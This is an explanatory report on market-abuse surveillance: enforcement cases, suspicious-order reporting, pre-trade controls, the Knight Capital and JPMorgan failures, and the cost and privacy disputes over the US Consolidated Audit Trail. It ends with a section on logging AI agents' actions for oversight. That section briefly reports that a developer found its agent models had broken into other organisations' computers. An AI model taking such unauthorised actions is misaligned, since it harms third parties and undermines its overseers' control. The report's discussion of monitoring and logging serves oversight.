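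The equivalent clause in the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and the UK, covers only mass-market software, so it would not protect a program that a trading firm wrote for itself. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for such a clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted to leave room for domestic debate about regulating technology. The EU's AI Act also gives authorities access to source code in some circumstances.

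### Code as proof of intent

Prosecutions in which a program's design mattered make it easier to judge the case for preserving code. Michael Coscia could explain the cancellations in his order records by pointing out that fast traders cancel most of their orders. He had a harder time explaining why his software cancelled a large order once any part of it had filled, because a trader who wants 100 contracts and has bought five normally leaves the order for the other 95 open.

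Even this rule has an innocent use, since a market maker may withdraw its quotes after a partial fill for fear that the other side is better informed. The programmer's testimony that Coscia wanted a decoy to "pump" the market addressed that possibility. Together, the rule in the software and the instruction behind it made a much stronger case than either would have alone. Nothing in the appeals court's opinion indicates that either one started the investigation.

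Athena Capital Research, the high-frequency firm that the SEC fined in 2014, used an algorithm that its staff called Gravy. At the end of each day, Nasdaq held an auction to set closing prices and announced beforehand if a stock had more buyers than sellers, or the reverse. Athena took the other side of these imbalances. Here is how that could work, with invented numbers:

1. The auction has 50,000 more shares to buy than to sell, and Athena commits to selling 50,000 at the closing price.
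2. It buys 40,000 shares in the ordinary market at $20.00.
3. In the last two seconds it buys another 10,000 at an average of $20.03, which pushes the price up to $20.05.
4. The auction closes at $20.05, and Athena sells all 50,000 shares at that price.

Athena makes $2,000 on the first batch and $200 on the second. If the price had stayed at $20.00, it would have made nothing. The SEC found that Athena did this on almost every trading day from June to December 2009 and that its trades often made up more than 70% of Nasdaq's volume in the affected stocks in the final seconds.

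The code of Athena's program, Gravy, would have shown that it bought or sold heavily just before the close, which a firm might do simply because it needed the shares. The evidence of intent came largely from the staff, who had compiled a spreadsheet of the price movements that an early version caused and had written e-mails calling what they were doing "owning the game". Athena settled without admitting or denying the findings. When the SEC announced the case, it did not explain what had first drawn its attention to the firm.

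### A hidden error at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg was an investment manager that chose shares with a computer model. In April 2007, its programmers introduced an error into the code. Some parts of the model expressed risk as decimals and others as percentages, and the program that assembled the portfolios did not convert between them. A risk of 20% could therefore enter the calculation as 0.2%, and the model gave too little weight to some of the risks it was supposed to control.

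An employee discovered the error in June 2009. According to the SEC, a senior official told colleagues to keep quiet about it and not to fix it immediately. The firm corrected the model that autumn but told the SEC only in March 2010, after learning that the agency was about to examine it. Clients found out in April. In 2011 the firm agreed to repay them $217 million and to pay a $25 million penalty. Its co-founder Barr Rosenberg later paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry.

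This case was about deceiving clients, not manipulating the market, but it is a costly example of the gap Cliff described between what a firm believes it is running and what it is running. For two years, an honest description of the model would have been wrong. Reading the code would have helped only if an examiner had noticed a missing conversion that the model's own developers had overlooked. The regulator learned of the problem because an employee had found it and an examination was coming. Once the error was known, a history of code changes would be valuable because it can show when the error began and therefore which clients lost money.

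### Settings, data and trained models

AXA Rosenberg's mistake was at least visible in the code. In other programs, much of the behaviour comes from somewhere else.

Changing a setting may be enough to change a program's strategy. For example, a program might place an order and cancel it after T milliseconds if it has not filled. If T is 60,000, the order stays open for a minute and anyone can trade with it, but if T is 50, few people could react in time. The code is the same in both cases, and the value of T may be stored in a separate file that a trader can edit at any moment.

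Programs that learn from data make the code less informative still. Suppose a simple one calculates

score = a × order imbalance + b × recent price change

and buys if the score is above zero, or sells if it is below. Training sets the values of a and b. At one moment the imbalance is 0.4, meaning more buyers than sellers, and the recent price change is −0.1. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, the score is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the program buys. The firm then retrains it on newer data, which lowers a to 0.2. In the same situation the score is now 0.08 − 0.1 = −0.02, and the program sells. Nobody has touched the code.

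Cliff foresaw this problem in 2011. He wrote that a complete description of an adaptive program would have to include its internal state and probably the data it had learned from, and that even its designers might eventually be unable to explain what it was doing. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* points out that many AI tools may not be explainable.

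A person can read a model that has two trained values, but reading is not much use when there are millions. Investigators can still run the larger model if the firm has kept the right version of the code, the settings, the trained values and the inputs. In the example, they could replay the original purchase with the imbalance set to zero. The score would fall from 0.1 to −0.1 and the program would sell, so they would know that the imbalance had caused it to buy.

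Firms that buy their algorithms may be unable to give regulators strategy descriptions or source code. Some respondents told ESMA in 2021 that suppliers' intellectual property rights kept them from seeing the code and data they needed to test the algorithms properly. Under the 2016 version of Regulation AT, a US firm would have been legally responsible for producing its supplier's code, but suppliers had already said they would not release it.

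## Monitoring by trading firms and exchanges

Regulators get many of their leads from the firms and exchanges they supervise. Over 70% of the FCA's market abuse investigations open in April 2025 began with a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR), according to a speech by its joint head of enforcement, Chambers (2025). Firms and exchanges send these reports because the law requires them to search their own records for signs of abuse.

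### The duty to look

Article 16 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept after Brexit, requires anyone who professionally arranges or executes trades to have systems for detecting suspicious orders. They must tell their national authority without delay once they reasonably suspect insider dealing or manipulation. Exchanges have a parallel duty, and both duties cover orders that were never executed.

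RTS 6 also requires algorithmic trading firms to run an automated surveillance system that covers every order they submit, including their clients' orders. The system must be able to replay past trading and, unless part of the process is manual, produce alerts by the start of the next trading day. At least once a year, firms must review whether the system raises too many false alarms or misses too much.

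In the United States, exchanges are legally responsible for policing their own members, and many stock and options exchanges pay FINRA to do part of this work. FINRA can use the CAT to follow a trader across exchanges and brokers, while a futures exchange mainly watches its own market. Brokers must also supervise trading, and a broker that suspects a customer files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury Department's financial crime unit. These reports are not an exact equivalent of the STOR, and the rules for them were written mainly to combat money laundering.

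### One alert, from pattern to case

Suppose a London broker's client trades by algorithm. The algorithm enters sell orders for 40,000 shares slightly above the market price. The price dips, the algorithm buys 1,000 shares, and less than a second later it cancels all the sell orders.

The broker's surveillance system raises an alert if, within two seconds of a trade, orders at least ten times its size are cancelled on the other side of the book. Here the cancelled orders are forty times the size of the trade, so an analyst finds an alert on Tuesday morning.

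The threshold of ten is a compromise between catching spoofers and limiting the number of alerts. If it produces 200 alerts a day across all clients, and each takes 15 minutes to check, the broker needs 50 hours of analysts' time a day. Lowering the threshold to five might catch a more careful spoofer, but if it also raised the number of alerts to 900, the broker would need 225 hours. In its 2025 review of ten trading firms, the FCA found that some had few staff to handle a large volume of alerts, and that some had invested too little in their surveillance systems.

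The analyst replays the order book and looks for an innocent explanation. A market maker might have withdrawn its sell orders because the price of a related share had just jumped, but it would then probably have changed its buy orders too. This client left its buy orders unchanged. The analyst also finds sixty similar episodes over the previous three weeks. Compliance staff review the evidence and send the FCA a STOR.

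The FCA aims to triage each report within 30 days. Staff may close it, pass it to a foreign regulator or open a preliminary review to gather more information. In 2024 the FCA took an average of 80 days from receiving a report to closing it or finishing any preliminary review, according to its *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025). If the review suggests serious misconduct, the FCA may open a formal investigation, obtain messages and bank records, and eventually bring a case.

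Chambers described a case that followed this route. A STOR prompted the FCA to examine its trading data, and the FCA later charged five people with insider dealing, including a former analyst at the asset manager Janus Henderson. It alleged that they made about £1.5 million. Their trial was still under way when she spoke.

### How many reports firms send

According to ESMA's *Report On Suspicious Transaction and Order Reports (STORs)* (2025), authorities in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein received 5,981 STORs in 2024, 8% fewer than the year before. They also received 782 other notifications, such as general complaints. Of the combined total, 57% concerned insider trading and 41% manipulation. Investment firms sent 76% and trading venues 12%.

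The FCA received 3,806 STORs in 2025. Its monthly figures add up as follows:

| Market | Insider dealing | Manipulation | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 2,969 | 449 | 3 |
| Commodities | 24 | 163 | 0 |
| Bonds and other fixed income | 131 | 42 | 0 |
| Currencies | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 3,124 | 679 | 3 |

Most reports concern insider dealing because most are about shares. But in commodities, 87% of reports concerned manipulation. Reports of insider dealing fell by 21% from 2024, according to the law firm Hickman & Rose's note *Tom Bushnell helps explain 21% drop in insider dealing STORs* (2026), while reports of manipulation rose from 581 to 679.

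Neither regulator's figures separate manipulation by algorithms from manipulation by people. The figures also don't show how many reports began with an automated alert and how many with an employee who noticed something odd. Firms' surveillance of order records clearly helps to start cases, but it is unknown how often it exposes a manipulative algorithm.

### How many reports lead to a case

The best breakdown of outcomes is in the FCA's *Freedom of Information* (2020), a reply to a public request. It covers the 1,262 STORs that the FCA received between 1 March and 16 July 2020:

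| Outcome by mid-July | Reports |
|---|---|
| Closed after triage | 486 |
| Sent to an overseas regulator | 388 |
| Still in triage | 283 |
| Sent to preliminary review | 105 |

The FCA had finished 13 of the 105 preliminary reviews, and 4 of those had led to investigations. So at least 0.3% of the reports resulted in an FCA investigation, and the eventual share was probably higher. About 11% of the reports that had completed triage went to preliminary review, and if 4 in 13 of those led to an investigation, the final share would be about 3%. But the reviews that finish first may be unusually clear cases, so this is only a rough guess. It also leaves out any investigations that foreign regulators opened.

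The rate appears similarly low in older figures. The Law Gazette reported that the FCA received 5,107 reports of suspected insider dealing in 2018 and opened 61 investigations between April 2018 and early March 2019. The FCA had begun nine insider dealing prosecutions since April 2014, resulting in six convictions.

The FCA's *Information on insider dealing* (2023) cautions against calculating conversion rates because one case may draw on a single alert or on dozens of alerts and STORs. If twenty brokers report the same group of traders, one investigation deals with all twenty reports, but a simple ratio would count nineteen of them as unproductive.

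A low rate is also compatible with Chambers's figure of over 70%. Suppose the FCA receives 4,000 STORs and opens 40 investigations, 30 of which began with a STOR. Then 75% of the investigations began with a STOR, even though fewer than 1% of STORs led to an investigation.

There are no comparable figures for the EU. ESMA's report on STORs gives no enforcement outcomes. ESMA separately counted more than 970 sanctions in 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA publishes second consolidated report on sanctions for 2024* (2025), but that count covers every financial sector within ESMA's remit and does not link sanctions to STORs.

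### Stopping an order before it trades

By the time an analyst reads an alert on Tuesday, Monday's damage is done. Pre-trade controls are meant to prevent it. Under RTS 6, algorithmic trading firms must have:

- price collars, which block orders priced too far from the market
- limits on the value and number of shares in an order
- limits on how many messages a firm sends to submit, change or cancel orders
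- throttles, which disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on

A firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange at once, which the rules call kill functionality. The trader in charge and independent risk staff must both monitor the firm's algorithms while they trade, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of an event.

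Suppose a share trades at £5.00 and the firm sets a collar of 5% either way. If a misplaced decimal point makes its algorithm bid £50, the collar blocks the order because it is above the £5.25 limit. The collar works without considering why the algorithm placed the order, which also makes it little use against spoofing, since a spoofer's orders can have ordinary prices and sizes.

A flash crash hit Nordic stock markets in 2022. ESMA and the national authorities responded in 2024 with a joint review of pre-trade controls, and ESMA used the results in its February 2026 briefing. Most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but their practices often differed and were not always robust. ESMA does not say how many firms fell short.

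The briefing distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. Changing its limits requires a review that involves the risk and compliance departments. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may then proceed. ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones.

ESMA also expects firms to check both the whole order, called the parent order, and the child orders it is split into. Suppose a client wants 20,000 shares, but an employee types 200,000. The algorithm splits the order into child orders of 500 shares each, all of which pass a limit of 10,000 shares per order. A limit of 50,000 on the parent order would catch the typing error. A third check adds up the child orders as they go out, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop and buys too many shares.

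Firms cannot leave these controls to the exchange or a software supplier. A broker that gives clients direct access to an exchange must apply its own controls to their orders, even if the clients have controls too.

### Pre-trade controls and AI

Some firms now use AI, including generative AI, to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm turns into orders, often with no human involvement. When firms set pre-trade limits, ESMA expects them to consider the full range of signals their systems might act on and whether the technology behind those signals is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. If it isn't, a successful test may not show what the system will do next time. A hard limit on the resulting order still works in that case, so pre-trade controls become more useful as signals become harder to predict.

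ESMA also wants national authorities to check how firms account for AI in their yearly self-assessments. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, advises firms to address AI specifically in these assessments. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, but the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

### Knight Capital's unread e-mails

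Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software error that its own systems had flagged before the market opened. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the following account:

| Date or time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a trading function called Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers |
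| 2005 | Programmers move the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and do not retest it |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code, but a technician misses one of eight servers |
| 1 August, about 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sends the first of 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens |
| The next 45 minutes or so | The eighth server sends millions of unwanted orders |

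The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. On seven servers the flag activated the new function, but on the eighth it activated Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks.

The e-mails went to a group of employees almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards. The SEC concluded that building them into the firm's monitoring could have prevented the losses.

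Senior staff noticed a large position building up when trading began, but they couldn't quickly tell where it was coming from. The account that held it had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. While trying to fix the problem, employees removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so those began to malfunction as well. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

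A control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the fault almost immediately. Knight had broken a rule, adopted by the SEC in 2010, that required brokers to have controls against erroneous and duplicate orders. It paid $12 million to settle, according to an NYU Law database, far less than it had lost in the market.

### JPMorgan's missing orders

In June 2021, while adding a new exchange to its systems, JPMorgan discovered that it had not been monitoring all the trading on at least 30 venues because some orders never reached its surveillance system. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024), the largest gap was on one US exchange, where the bank failed to monitor billions of order messages from 2014 to 2021, more than 99% of its order messages there. The CFTC did not publish an exact number.

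JPMorgan said that most of the messages came from three large algorithmic trading firms that used the bank's access to the exchange. The bank had not configured some of its data feeds properly, so much of the exchange's data never entered the surveillance system, though the data itself may well have been perfect. Each quarter the bank checked that certain surveillance data was complete, but it left out data that came directly from exchanges because staff had assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" that needed no testing.

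Comparing message counts would have revealed the problem. If an exchange recorded a million messages from a bank in one day and the bank's surveillance system received 8,000, then 99.2% are missing. Without that comparison, the bank can't easily tell a broken feed from a well-behaved client, because neither produces alerts.

When JPMorgan settled an earlier spoofing case with the CFTC in 2020, it told the agency that its systems monitored trading on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. JPMorgan says it did not yet know about the gaps in this monitoring. The bank reported them to the CFTC in 2021, and the CFTC's enforcement staff began investigating in 2022, according to Davis Polk's *JPMorgan resolves trade surveillance matter with the CFTC for $100 million*. In May 2024 the CFTC imposed a $200 million penalty, half of which it offset against payments to two banking regulators. It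 also ordered the bank to review the unmonitored trading for misconduct.

British firms have made similar mistakes. The FCA newsletter *Market Watch 79* describes a firm that failed to monitor some of its trading on one venue for several years. The firm's other trading was still producing alerts, which may have reassured staff that the system was working. At a second firm, nobody had activated a news feed that the insider dealing alerts needed. The firm missed suspicious trades for over three years and found the error only after the FCA inquired, according to a summary by the consultancy IQ-EQ.

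### Why a firm would report itself or its clients

A broker that reports a client may lose the client's commissions, and a firm that reports its own trader risks being investigated itself. Firms also choose the thresholds for their alerts, so a firm that would rather not find misconduct can set them high. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a high threshold is meant to avoid finding misconduct or to reduce false alarms.

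Penalties give firms a reason to report anyway. JPMorgan paid for failing to monitor trades, and the CFTC didn't have to show that anyone had used the gap to manipulate the market. The threat is weaker in Britain. The FCA's *Delivering assertive action on market abuse* records three enforcement outcomes against firms for poor market abuse controls in the year to March 2023 and none in the following two years. Fines for such failures totalled just over £17 million across the three years, which a large bank could easily afford. The FCA can also restrict a firm's business, and it required one broker to get permission before taking on new customers for contracts for difference, a type of derivative. Experts told Compliance Week that firms may report partly to keep their freedom to police themselves.

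The exchange also keeps its own record of every order a firm sends it and must report suspicious ones itself. If the exchange reports sixty episodes of apparent spoofing and the client's broker has reported none, the regulator will want to know why. Rival traders can complain too. According to Financial Institutions News (2026), the FCA received 302 "market observations", a category separate from STORs, in 2025, and nearly 200 of them concerned manipulation.

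These outside checks work much better for spoofing, which shows up in the order book, than for insider dealing. A broker knows more about its client than the exchange does, and may be the only one able to suspect that the client has inside information.

In 2024, 659 investment firms in the countries ESMA surveyed sent at least one STOR, which suggests that firms do report their clients. The figures don't show how many reported their own traders, where the conflict of interest is greatest. Penalties for missing abuse may encourage firms to report weak suspicions to protect themselves, which would help explain why so few reports lead to investigations.

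Firms can also act without waiting for the regulator. In the year to March 2025, firms in Britain closed 357 accounts that they suspected clients were using for market abuse, up from 255 the year before. Closing an account stops the abuse at that firm, but the client may open an account at another, as Frank Cerisano did after his first broker caught him spoofing.

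## Cost, ownership and privacy of the US Consolidated Audit Trail

Trading firms and exchanges each pay for and control their own surveillance, but the CAT collects records from all of them. For more than a decade, the exchanges, the brokers and the SEC have argued about who should pay for it, who should control it and how much data it should hold about individual investors. In November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the system.

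| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The SEC first proposes a consolidated audit trail, twenty days after the Flash Crash |
| July 2012 | It adopts Rule 613, which orders the exchanges and FINRA to build one jointly |
| November 2016 | It approves their plan |
| June 2020 | Brokers begin reporting orders |
| September 2023 | The SEC approves a model for sharing the cost with brokers |
| July 2024 | The exchanges and FINRA declare the CAT complete |
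| July 2025 | An appeals court rejects the cost-sharing model |
| March 2026 | The SEC approves a revised model and a package of cost cuts |
| April 2026 | It asks for comments on the whole system in a concept release |
| 20 November 2026 | It proposes to run the CAT itself, with money from Congress |
| 25 January 2027 | Comments on the proposal are due |

### Ten times more data than planned

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges and FINRA initially approved a 2025 budget of more than $248 million, according to the SEC's concept release. They then approved a budget of about $156 million for 2026.

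The plan assumed 58 billion records a day over 252 trading days, or about 14.6 trillion a year. The CAT took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024.

Much of the excess probably comes from algorithms that quote prices for options. SEC staff calculated that the median daily number of options quotes rose nearly 28-fold, from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Suppose ten market makers each quote prices for 500 options on a company's shares. If the share price moves by a cent and they all update every quote, they produce 5,000 new quotes without any trades.

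Dividing the running cost by the volume gives a rough unit cost:

| | Cost | Records or events | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 estimate | $55.8 million | 14.6 trillion | $3.82 |
| First 2025 budget, at 2024 volume | $248 million | 154 trillion | $1.61 |
| 2026 budget, at 2024 volume | $156 million | 154 trillion | $1.01 |

At the planned $3.82 per million events, 154 trillion events would have cost about $588 million. The CAT went over budget because it had to record far more events than the planners expected, not because each record was unusually expensive. Some fall in the unit cost was predictable, since the operator can spread fixed costs over more events.

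The comparison is crude because the budgets and volumes come from different years, and because the plan counted "records" while the later figures count "events", which may not be quite the same. It also leaves out the cost of the regulators' own analysts and, above all, what brokers and exchanges spend on preparing their reports, correcting errors and keeping their clocks accurate. If 1,000 firms each spent $250,000 a year on this, the total would be $250 million, slightly more than the original 2025 budget for the central system.

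The SEC has cut the budget partly by reducing what the CAT is required to do. The operator previously had to produce a first set of links between records by 9 p.m. on the day after a trade and a final set four days later, so it processed the same data twice. The SEC relaxed these requirements in an order of September 2025, according to its fact sheet *Reducing the Operating Costs of the Consolidated Audit Trail*. In March 2026 it loosened deadlines further, dropped several reporting requirements, introduced a spending cap and allowed the deletion of data more than three years old. It expected savings of $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, plus another $19.4 million to $24.1 million, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). The CAT's joint company had forecast savings of $55 million to $73 million when it proposed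 an amendment in December 2025, the law firm Katten reported.

Three years of data is plenty for catching someone like Sergei Polevikov, who traded ahead of his employers' orders about 500 times a year. It is less useful for catching a front-runner who does this only twice a year, leaving six trades in the database. If a million accounts traded at random, with even odds of matching each time, about 15,600 would match on all six trades by chance. Six years of data would include twelve trades, and only about 244 accounts would match on all of them.

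### Who should pay

The exchanges and FINRA paid the full cost of the CAT from 2012 until the SEC approved a cost-sharing model in September 2023, according to CAT NMS Plan's *How is the cost of the CAT being funded?*. Under that model, brokers share the cost with the exchanges and FINRA through fees on executed shares, or the equivalent in options. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) proposes to charge brokers $0.000001 a share from May to December 2026. At that rate, the broker that bought 20,000 shares for the pension fund in the first section would owe two cents.

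Brokers still objected to the model. The trading firm Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association (ASA), a trade group for financial firms, challenged it in court, and in July 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit vacated the SEC's order. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025), the court put its ruling on hold to give the SEC time for an economic analysis. The SEC could not reasonably reuse its 2016 cost estimate for that analysis, because the estimate was less than a quarter of the first 2025 budget.

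The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) introduced a revised funding model on 16 March 2026. Eight days later, the ASA and others challenged the funding model again in the same court.

A class action in Texas, *Davidson v. Atkins*, goes further and disputes the SEC's authority to make the exchanges build and operate the CAT. In February 2026 the judge granted the SEC's request to keep the case on hold until 15 July. If the SEC takes over the CAT, it will no longer need to make the exchanges run it, but the government's collection of the data would then be simpler to challenge.

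### How two exchange groups can block a decision

A committee of the exchanges and FINRA governs the CAT. In its June 2026 letter to the SEC, FINRA blames this arrangement for much of the CAT's trouble. Each of the 28 members has one vote, and important decisions need 19 votes, such as those on fees, major contracts, litigation and changes to the plan.

Companies that own several exchanges get a vote for each one. The SEC's list of members gives these totals for the four large groups:

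| Group | Votes |
|---|---|
| Cboe | 6 |
| Nasdaq | 6 |
| New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) | 5 |
| MIAX | 4 |
| FINRA and the remaining exchanges | 7 |

FINRA says that exchanges with the same owner vote together in practice. A decision needs 19 of the 28 votes, so ten votes can block it. Any two of the four exchange groups can therefore block a decision, except NYSE and MIAX, which have nine votes between them. All four groups together have 21 votes, enough to pass a decision without anyone else. FINRA has one vote, and it oversees the more than 40% of US share trading that takes place away from exchanges.

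Brokers pay fees but have no vote. The SEC has no vote either, although it wrote the requirements that determine most of the cost and is one of the main users of the data. Nearly everyone therefore has little incentive to keep costs down. The SEC can ask for features that others will pay for, and an exchange that wants a cheaper system has to persuade its competitors, who may prefer to divide the bill differently. FINRA notes that there was still no permanent funding model eleven years after the members filed their first funding proposal.

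FINRA has a stake in the CAT's future. It wants the exchanges and itself to recover the money they lent to build the system, and its subsidiary might continue to operate it under the SEC. But FINRA had already warned in 2010, before the SEC adopted Rule 613, that a joint plan would be an inefficient way to make continual technical changes. The SEC makes a similar criticism in its November proposal, saying that disputes about cost and priorities are hard to resolve because each exchange has one vote and the SEC has none, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

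### The November 2026 proposal

The SEC has proposed replacing Rule 613 with a new Rule 17a-26. Exchanges, FINRA and brokers would report substantially the same data as now, but directly to the SEC or to an organisation it chooses. Congress would fund the system through the SEC's budget (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

The rule would also require firms to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, the tolerance that already applies to brokers. Clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports would have to stay within one second. Firms would check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep logs of those checks for at least three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

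When the SEC asked for comments in April, organisations that had disagreed about the old funding model supported funding from Congress. They included FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents brokers. Their agreement is less significant than it looks because they would all like somebody else to pay. FINRA expects the money to come partly from Section 31 fees, which the SEC already collects on trades, so investors and firms may still end up paying much of the cost.

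There is more disagreement about the order of the steps. SIFMA (2026) asked the SEC to take over the funding first and end the joint plan later. Better Markets, the advocacy group that wants the SEC to keep the CAT, also wants the money secured before the SEC assumes control, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control* (2026). Securing the money first is sensible because the exchanges and FINRA have a legal duty to keep the CAT running, even while they argue about who pays, but Congress can approve less than the SEC asks for. If it did, the SEC would have to shrink the CAT or take money from its other work. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in August that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027, FTF News reported.

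If the SEC controlled the audit trail, the same agency would order features and pay to run them. If keeping a fourth year of data cost $10 million, the SEC would have to choose between the data and, say, forty more investigators. But it would not face that choice over firms' own reporting costs. If it added a field that every broker had to fill in, the brokers would still pay to collect the information, and their only formal say would be a comment letter.

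The exchanges would also lose control of data they use to police their own members. Nasdaq and Cboe have asked that all the exchanges and FINRA have equal access to it.

### Removing investors' names

The original plan called for the CAT to hold a great deal of personal information alongside the trades. The SEC has since removed it in stages:

| Date | What the SEC let the CAT stop collecting or delete |
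|---|---|
| March 2020 | Individuals' social security or taxpayer numbers, dates of birth and account numbers |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and years of birth of individuals in the United States |
| January 2026 | Names and addresses of companies, foreign individuals and authorised traders; foreign individuals' years of birth; employer identification numbers; customer and account data collected earlier |

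The first two changes began as exemptions, and in January 2026 the SEC made them a permanent part of the plan. The CAT still identifies each customer by a code.

An investigator can get the name of the customer behind a code by sending a blue sheet request to a broker where the customer traded. The SEC acknowledges that regulators have relied on blue sheets more than it expected when it approved the CAT in 2016. This has made the blue sheet system harder to retire, so brokers have to maintain both it and the CAT.

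Critics of the CAT made two objections to the original design. The security objection was that a thief who broke into a single database could steal the identities and trading histories of millions of investors. The ASA's president, Chris Iacovella, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The civil liberties objection was that the government was recording everyone's trades without a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing. PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups* reports that industry critics have described this as "Orwellian".

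Removing names and taxpayer numbers does much to address the first objection, because a stolen copy of the CAT is now of little use for opening a bank account in somebody else's name. But the trades themselves can identify people. US law requires company directors to disclose when they buy shares in their own company. Suppose a director discloses that she bought 3,700 shares on 4 March at an average of $41.26. A thief could look for the one customer code with that purchase and then see everything else she had traded, through every broker.

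The change does much less to address the civil-liberties objection. The SEC can still follow each investor's trading by the investor's code, and it can get the name through its ordinary power to demand brokers' records, without a judge's approval. But it now has to pick out particular trades before it sees whose they were, and each request leaves a record that someone could later check.

The SEC (2020) responded to its critics by proposing stricter security rules for the CAT. It said that removing sensitive personal data would greatly reduce the risk to investors without harming the CAT's operational effectiveness. Jay Clayton, its chairman at the time, called data security an essential pillar of the system. FINRA argues that regulators cannot police markets this fast and fragmented without a record of all the trading in one place. That is a good argument for collecting everyone's orders,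 but it does not show that the record must include their names.

The SEC's own security is also in question. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the SEC's inspector general was looking into leaked case files. The ASA cited the leak as proof that holding personal data is dangerous. The files did not come from the CAT, so the leak is little evidence of how well the CAT's operator protects it. The leak is more relevant to the November proposal, under which the SEC would own the whole database. The ASA nevertheless welcomed that proposal.

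### What investigators lose

Removing the names should make little difference to statistical searches for repeated front-running or spoofing, because the analyst only needs to know that the same customer made all the trades, which the code shows.

Names matter more when the suspicion starts with an event. Suppose 300 people bought a company's shares through 40 brokers in the week before a takeover. With names in the CAT, an analyst could list all 300 with a single search and look for anyone connected to the deal, rather than having to send 40 requests, wait for the replies and combine them. When the SEC adopted Rule 613 in 2012, it said that identifying customers this way was very labour-intensive, slow and prone to error, and that customer information would be an important part of effective surveillance.

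The privacy gain in this example is also smaller than it seems, because the SEC still gets the names of all 300 buyers, nearly all of them innocent, though it holds them in its blue sheet files.

The loss of addresses may matter most when someone trades through a relative. Polevikov traded through his wife's account, and the CAT would have given her a code with no visible connection to him. If the database had held addresses, an analyst could have compared them with those of the asset managers' employees and perhaps found the couple's home on both lists. Without addresses, the analyst must first notice the suspicious timing of her trades, then ask her broker who she is, and then find out whom she married.

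## What AI agent logs contain, what the law requires and what they have revealed

No authority routinely collects records of AI agents' actions in the way that the CAT collects records of orders. Several companies each hold part of an agent's action log, and they mostly decide for themselves what to keep. The EU will begin to require automatic logs for some agents in December 2027. One of the fullest public accounts of what such logs can reveal comes from a developer that searched its own logs in the summer of 2026 and found that its models had broken into other organisations' computers.

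### One task, from instruction to payment

An agent combines a language model, which produces text, with ordinary software that acts on that text. The software sends the model the user's instruction and a list of tools the model may use. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to use one of those tools. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next request. Many models also write out their reasoning before each step.

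Suppose an office manager, Ms Ruiz, asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice for €480. A simplified log, with invented details, might look like this:

| Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Instruction | Ruiz: pay invoice 771 if it matches the job sheet |
| 10:00:02 | Written reasoning | The job sheet needs checking before any payment |
| 10:00:03 | Tool call | Open job sheet 771 |
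| 10:00:04 | Result | Work finished on 3 March, agreed price €480 |
| 10:00:06 | Tool call | Pay €480 to the plumber's account |
| 10:00:06 | Approval request | Payments above €250 need a person's consent |
| 10:02:41 | Approval | Ruiz approves |
| 10:02:52 | Error | No response from the bank |
| 10:02:53 | Tool call | Pay €480 to the plumber's account |
| 10:02:54 | Result | Payment made, reference P5531 |
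| 10:02:56 | Output | Message to Ruiz: invoice 771 is paid |

Each entry would usually also carry codes for the session, the user and the version of the model.

The plumber may have received €960, because the first payment request could have reached the bank even though no reply came back. Only the bank's records would show whether it did. The log also shows that Ruiz took two and a half minutes to approve the payment, but not whether she looked at the invoice.

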